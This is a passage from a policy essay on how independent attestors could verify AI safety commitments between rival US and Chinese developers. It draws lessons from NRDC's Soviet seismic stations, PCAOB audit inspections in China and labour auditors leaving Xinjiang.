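That would be a reason to have products tested, though, which B could do without letting anyone read its internal logs. So far, a few Chinese companies have done more than the law requires on products, but none has publicly offered to let an outsider see its internal use.

Reciprocity is a better reason to accept a full inspection. If A is ahead, A gives up more by promising restraint, and B has more to gain from knowing that A is keeping the promise. B can learn this only if A admits an attestor, and A won't admit one unless B does too. This argument depends on B believing the attestation about A, which is another reason to involve a Chinese evaluator.

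Beijing might also want something from Washington in return. Chinese participants told the Asia Society that the goodwill gesture they most wanted was the removal of companies from the American Entity List, and that Washington would give up little by doing this. Removing a listed company such as Zhipu would also eliminate one of the export-licence problems that an American inspector faces. Under a larger bargain, sometimes called "chips for safety", the US would relax its controls on advanced chips in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Congress would be much more likely to object to that.

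Political conditions are at least more favorable than they were. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up a government dialogue on AI, which looked likely to end a two-year freeze, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The previous attempt, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

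### Why they might refuse

The computing records that an attestor needs would show how many advanced chips B has, where they are and perhaps how it got them. In a country under American chip controls, this information may be more sensitive than anything about the models. B might fear that a leak would lead to new sanctions against it or its suppliers. The attestor could promise to report only whether the totals matched, but B would still have to trust an American organisation with the details.

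Beijing may also regard the exercise as a trap. Kimmel reports in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media have accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The US government's tests of DeepSeek probably deepened this suspicion by combining security findings with criticism of censorship. An attestor could help by keeping political content out of its work entirely, because whether B's model avoids certain subjects has nothing to do with the promise.

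China also has its own preferred forum, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founding members in July 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Officials might ask why China should admit METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, when it could send inspectors through a body it helped create. A would object to that body for the same reasons B objects to METR.

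Some Americans think the effort is hopeless for now. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith and that only maximum pressure through export controls will change its calculations. But Chinese participants told the Asia Society that American limits on computing leave developers with fewer resources for safety tests. Each side has an interest in making its argument. DeepSeek's policy and its contract with Concordia are some evidence against the most pessimistic view, because they show a leading company accepting some scrutiny. They don't show that the Chinese state would accept foreign scrutiny, which McGuire doubts.

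Chinese developers have also made few international promises. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to join OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI in signing an earlier set of voluntary safety commitments (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company that is reluctant to sign a general pledge alongside its competitors will be more reluctant to let someone check whether it has kept a specific one.

### Whose consent is decisive

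The permission an evaluator needs depends on how close it gets to B's internal conduct.

| Work | Consent needed | What A could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Testing published weights | Nobody's | What a released model can do |
| Testing a private model remotely | B's, and possibly that of the export-control authorities | What the model B supplied can do |
| Reading logs and interviewing staff at B | B's, the police's, and in practice that of the security and data authorities | Whether the safeguards ran on declared models |
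| Searching for undeclared training runs | All of the above, plus that of any outside data centres B uses | Whether B has a hidden model |

Everything below the first row requires B's consent, but the state's consent is decisive for the last two rows. B can't waive the law on state secrets or promise that the police won't question an inspector, so a contract with B provides very little assurance if the authorities object. If they approve, they can also press a reluctant company to cooperate, which the US government can't easily do under a voluntary accord.

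A leaders' agreement would therefore help only if it bound the officials who can stop an inspection. Approval from one ministry wouldn't bind the others or the security services. Beijing has previously let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese firms listed in New York, but only after the two governments agreed on the terms.

Before A and B sign anything, B should obtain written permission that names the responsible agency, the inspectors and the records they may read, and that allows the attestor to tell A about a breach. Officials could readily approve an inspection they expect to end well, so A would learn the most about whether the arrangement could work from their answer on disclosing breaches.

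## What earlier independent inspectors achieved between rival states

Governments have had to decide before whether to let foreign inspectors report bad news about their side. In 1986 the Soviet Union let an American nonprofit put instruments around its main nuclear test site. In 2022 China let American inspectors read Chinese auditors' files, after obstructing them for more than a decade. But in 2020 several auditing firms stopped checking factories in Xinjiang because they couldn't trust the results. None of these inspectors examined a company on behalf of its competitor, so an attestor between US and Chinese developers would have a harder job in at least that respect.

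### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan and Nevada

A 1974 treaty limited Soviet and American underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By the mid-1980s the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the limit and arguing that nobody could reliably verify a complete test ban. Scientists can use seismometers to detect an underground explosion and estimate its size, but the estimate depends on the rock the seismic waves pass through, and American scientists had few measurements from inside the Soviet Union.

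The Americans and the Soviets both had the idea of placing seismometers near nuclear test sites. According to *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), Velikhov told an American colleague in October 1985 that Moscow would accept foreign seismometers near its test site in Kazakhstan. He was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a friend of Mikhail Gorbachev from their student days. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental and arms control group, was already promoting stations at both countries' sites. He presented the plan in Moscow in May 1986, and NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement on 28 May.

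Foundations and private donors paid for the American part, and the Soviets built the facilities. Cochran (1987) recalls in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated its first-year costs at $2.4 million.

The agreement was private only on the American side. Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea before the signing, but the Politburo was still divided. The Communist Party's Central Committee gave formal approval in *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986), dated 9 July, the day the first station opened. The resolution put the Academy in charge of receiving the Americans and ordered an interview in *Pravda* and a television report. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing the year before and wanted to show the world that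 he was serious.

By the end of August, American and Soviet seismologists were working side by side at three stations roughly 200 kilometres from the test site. According to Amramina and Pilipenko's Russian history of the project (2018), the Americans received geological data and could choose where to put their instruments, but they couldn't enter the test site.

The US government was less welcoming. It quickly licensed the export of the equipment, but it wouldn't let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed station sites around the Nevada test site unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the administration's preferred method of measuring one. The Soviet government refused, so the Soviet team got visas for only seven days and, while in California, chose the sites from slides, rock samples and maps. The Nevada network began full operation in early 1988, and Soviet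 specialists eventually installed their own equipment at one of its stations.

The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and ordered NRDC to switch off the Kazakh stations during each test. A military officer flew to each station a few days beforehand, and the team shut down and sealed the instruments. Getting the team back afterwards took so long that the stations were off about half the time that spring.

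These stations were meant to show that nobody could test in secret, so they were still useful even though they had to be switched off during tests. Each order to switch off gave NRDC advance notice of a test, and Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) points out that nobody had received official notice of Soviet tests before. In a second agreement, in June 1987, Moscow accepted continuous recording, including during tests, at five stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site.

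The stations produced good evidence. In September 1987 the Soviets set off three chemical explosions of 10 or 20 tons, and the instruments recorded all three clearly. Waves from an earthquake near New Zealand arrived just before one of them, and the seismologists could tell the two apart. The data also supported an innocent explanation for the supposed treaty violations. Seismic waves lose less strength under Kazakhstan than under Nevada, so Soviet explosions had looked bigger than they were.

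Specialists already knew most of this, participants told Amramina and Pilipenko. The project mattered because it showed politicians what seismologists had been saying for years. On 8 August 1986 a congressman held up the first seismogram from Kazakhstan, and the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year. Negotiators dropped the measure before it became law.

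Von Hippel and colleagues credit the project with reviving support in Congress for a test ban. Congress ordered an end to American testing in 1992, on condition that other countries stopped too, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, though it still isn't in force. Two of the four authors helped set up the project, and the end of the Cold War surely explains much of this progress. In 1987, Physics Today suggested only that the project may have helped restart negotiations.

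NRDC had described itself as an "honest broker" and was willing to hand the project over to the US government. In April 1988 a group of American research institutions and the US Geological Survey took it over with federal money. Two of NRDC's stations, at Arti and Obninsk, were later named in the protocol for verifying the 1974 treaty, as Cochran (1990) told the Senate in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*.

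### Inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies

A company that sells shares on an American stock exchange must have an auditor, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors. Congress created the board after the Enron scandal. It is legally a nonprofit corporation, like METR, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members, it can fine auditors and bar them from the work, and the law requires listed companies and brokers to fund it.

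Even with those powers, the board couldn't properly inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese authorities cited state secrets laws, among other reasons, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). For years, China faced very few consequences for refusing access.

In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reported for three years in a row that China was blocking inspections, the SEC would ban trading in the companies whose auditors the board couldn't inspect. The board made its first such finding in 2021. In August 2022 five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry.

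The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement lists three terms. The board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, its inspectors would see complete files and keep what they needed, and they could question anyone involved in the audits. The law firm Davis Polk noted that the full text stayed private.

The board then tested whether China would comply. It sent more than 30 inspectors to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC Hong Kong. They deliberately picked audits of the kinds Beijing had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. They started with five and added three more, one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. China's securities regulator arranged for witnesses to testify. According to the PCAOB's December *FACT SHEET* (2022), the Chinese authorities neither withheld nor redacted anything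 the inspectors requested.

In May 2023 the PCAOB reported that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means that the auditor didn't gather enough evidence to support its work. It doesn't prove that the client's accounts were false. The board said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. In November 2023 it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

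China didn't end the inspections in response. *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the board's chairman watched an inspection in Shanghai in October 2026 and met the head of the securities regulator. But the arrangement is under strain. In February the SEC's chair said that new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026).

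An American inspector criticised Chinese accounting firms by name and fined some of them, yet kept its access. This is the best precedent for the answer A needs from Beijing about disclosing breaches. But a public finding that DeepSeek had broken a commitment would embarrass Beijing much more than findings against accounting firms, two of which belonged to global networks.

### The auditors who left Xinjiang

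Western clothing brands used to rely on private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers in Xinjiang, the region in western China that grows most of the country's cotton. Either the brand or the factory paid the auditors. By 2020, researchers and journalists had gathered extensive evidence that the authorities were detaining Uyghurs in large numbers and placing others in jobs they couldn't safely refuse. Beijing denies using forced labour and describes the job placements as voluntary poverty relief.

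In September 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that five organisations would no longer offer labour audits in the region. They were Bureau Veritas of France, TÜV SÜD of Germany, RINA of Italy, and Sumerra and WRAP of the United States. TÜV SÜD descends from the boiler inspectors that Koivula and Tlaie admire. The five withdrew because heavy police controls had made it too hard to establish whether anyone was being forced to work, since workers under surveillance could hardly say so to an auditor. A US government advisory that July had described reports that officials had detained or threatened auditors, and that auditors had to use government interpreters.

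H&M said it would stop buying cotton from Xinjiang, and in March 2021 its products disappeared from China's main shopping apps after a boycott campaign. Other brands kept quiet or advertised their Xinjiang cotton to Chinese customers. In 2023, Volkswagen commissioned an audit of its joint-venture plant in the region. The German consultancy it hired worked with a Chinese law firm and reported no sign of forced labour, but the consultancy's staff publicly distanced themselves from the project. Volkswagen sold the plant in 2024.

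The US government stopped waiting for audits and banned imports of Xinjiang cotton in January 2021. Since June 2022, it has presumed that anything made in the region involves forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. A and B would be applying a milder version of this rule if they treated a missing attestation as a withdrawal.

The auditors who left were probably right to do so. If they had stayed, brands could have used their reports as evidence that nothing was wrong. A clean attestation from an inspector who couldn't ask questions would be worse than none, so an attestor should likewise be free to leave one developer and tell the other why.

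### Government consent

The table compares the three cases with an inspection of B.

| | Seismic stations | Audit inspections | Xinjiang labour audits | Inspection of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government consent | Soviet leadership agreed; Washington obstructed | Two Chinese agencies agreed in writing | None that auditors could rely on | Not yet given |
| Cost of refusing | Political embarrassment | Loss of American listings | Lost orders, later an import ban | A stops holding back |
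| Domestic partner | Soviet Academy of Sciences | Securities regulator and finance ministry | None able to protect the auditors | Perhaps Concordia AI or a state institute |
| Visible from a distance | Mostly | No | Partly | Only what B releases |

Both successful inspections had the host government's consent, and under Chinese law an inspection of B would need it too.

The Soviet case is encouraging because Moscow agreed within days to something it had resisted for decades. But Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing and wanted to prove it. Beijing hasn't promised to hold back AI development, so it has less to gain from showing that a Chinese company is doing so. The Soviet state also owned the test site, whereas an attestor would need both the company and the government to agree.

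During the seismic project, the Reagan administration's visa conditions kept Soviet scientists away from the Nevada stations for months, without a ban on the project itself. A Chinese evaluator who came to re-run tests at A could face the same obstacle. The Soviets went ahead in 1986 without equal access, but B has much less reason to do so.

### The cost of refusing

The audit dispute is the clearest example of a penalty getting inspectors in. The board had sought access for more than a decade and got it within two years of the new law. The threat worked because Chinese companies valued their American listings, the law set a deadline, and China could avoid the penalty completely by admitting the inspectors.

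A has no comparable threat. DeepSeek isn't listed on any stock exchange, and Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong. A can stop holding back if B shuts out the attestor, but that won't deter B if it would rather race. Congress could make access to American customers or chips depend on inspections, which might persuade Beijing to allow them. A private agreement between two companies can't grant or withhold that access.

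A large penalty doesn't always secure access for inspectors. Exporters lost a lot of business under the import ban on Xinjiang goods, but independent auditors still couldn't work freely in the region. Beijing could treat an accountant's files as a commercial matter, whereas it regarded Xinjiang as a matter of sovereignty and security. If it comes to see frontier AI as it sees Xinjiang, even the threat of losing the American market may not persuade it to admit evaluators.

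The American side must also face consequences if it refuses. Washington faced almost none for obstructing the Soviet seismologists, and the project continued without them.

### A partner inside the country

Velikhov was useful to NRDC because he was an insider. He could take the proposal to Gorbachev, and the Academy could arrange travel, land and electricity in a restricted area. In 1989 he and NRDC got permission to test radiation detectors on a real warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser, over the objections of the country's leading weapons designer. China's securities regulator helped the audit inspections in a similar way by producing witnesses and documents on time. It had its own reason to help, since Chinese companies wanted to keep their listings.

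Concordia AI is more independent than either of these partners but has far less influence. If A and B followed these precedents, they would choose a senior figure at Tsinghua or the Chinese Academy of Sciences who could call a minister if the police objected to an interview.

AI evaluators should be careful about copying NRDC's partnership with the Soviet Academy. NRDC didn't have to take the Academy's word for much, because its own seismologists worked at the stations with American instruments. The audit inspectors also read the files themselves. In a paired arrangement, the Chinese evaluator would read the files, so its loyalty would matter far more than Velikhov's did. The arrangement could separate the two roles by having a state institute arrange access and a more independent body do the examination.

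Local staff also face local pressure. In October 2020 the Better Cotton Initiative, a standards body based in Geneva, stopped its work in Xinjiang, citing persistent allegations of forced labour. In March 2021, during the boycott of H&M, its Shanghai office announced that it had never found a case of forced labour in Xinjiang. An attestor with offices in California and Beijing could similarly issue conflicting verdicts.

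### What can be measured from a distance

AI differs most from nuclear testing in what outsiders can detect. Stations in Norway were already recording seismic waves from Soviet nuclear tests. NRDC's instruments made the measurements more precise, but the Soviets could not have hidden a large test by expelling NRDC. Governments could also analyse the recordings themselves, so NRDC's open support for a test ban did little harm to its credibility. One of the project's scientists told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted to keep his distance from NRDC's politics, and he could do so without affecting the data.

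When B's researchers use a private model, no signal comparable to an explosion's seismic waves reaches California. Satellites can spot a large data centre, and its power supply gives a rough idea of its size, but a data centre serving customers looks much like one doing secret research. A seismologist needed to know only whether an explosion had happened and how big it was, whereas A needs to know which model B was using and whether the safeguards were on.

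Xinjiang is a closer match. Laboratories can often tell where cotton was grown from the chemistry of its fibres, and satellite images can show a fence around a factory. Neither method shows whether the garment workers were free to leave. Testing B's published models has the same limitation.

The audit inspections come closest to what an attestor would do at B, because the inspectors read files and question staff. They show that Americans can do this work on Chinese records, even those that officials consider sensitive. The most useful term to copy is the board's right to choose what it inspects without consulting anyone, because if B picked the logs, it could easily pick those from 20 good days.

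But the board starts with a known list of companies, because every company with American-listed shares has to register them. B's undeclared models wouldn't be on any list. The board also inspects audits that are already finished, and a year's delay does little harm. A would want to know within weeks if B stopped running its safeguards.

The nearest thing to a seismometer for AI would be a sealed meter in B's data centres that recorded how much computing each group of chips did. This falls under the infrastructure-based checks that Shih and colleagues discuss. Both sides would want to examine the meter first, A to be sure that it couldn't be fooled and B to be sure that it recorded nothing else. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar worry about surveillance flights by letting the observed country inspect the visiting aircraft or supply its own, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025)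 explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

B might then ask for the right to switch the meter off during sensitive work, as the Soviet military did with the seismometers in Kazakhstan in 1987. That was tolerable because the Soviets had ended their moratorium and were free to test. But B's promise would cover every day from January to March, so A would have to assume that B might have broken the promise during any hour the meter was off.
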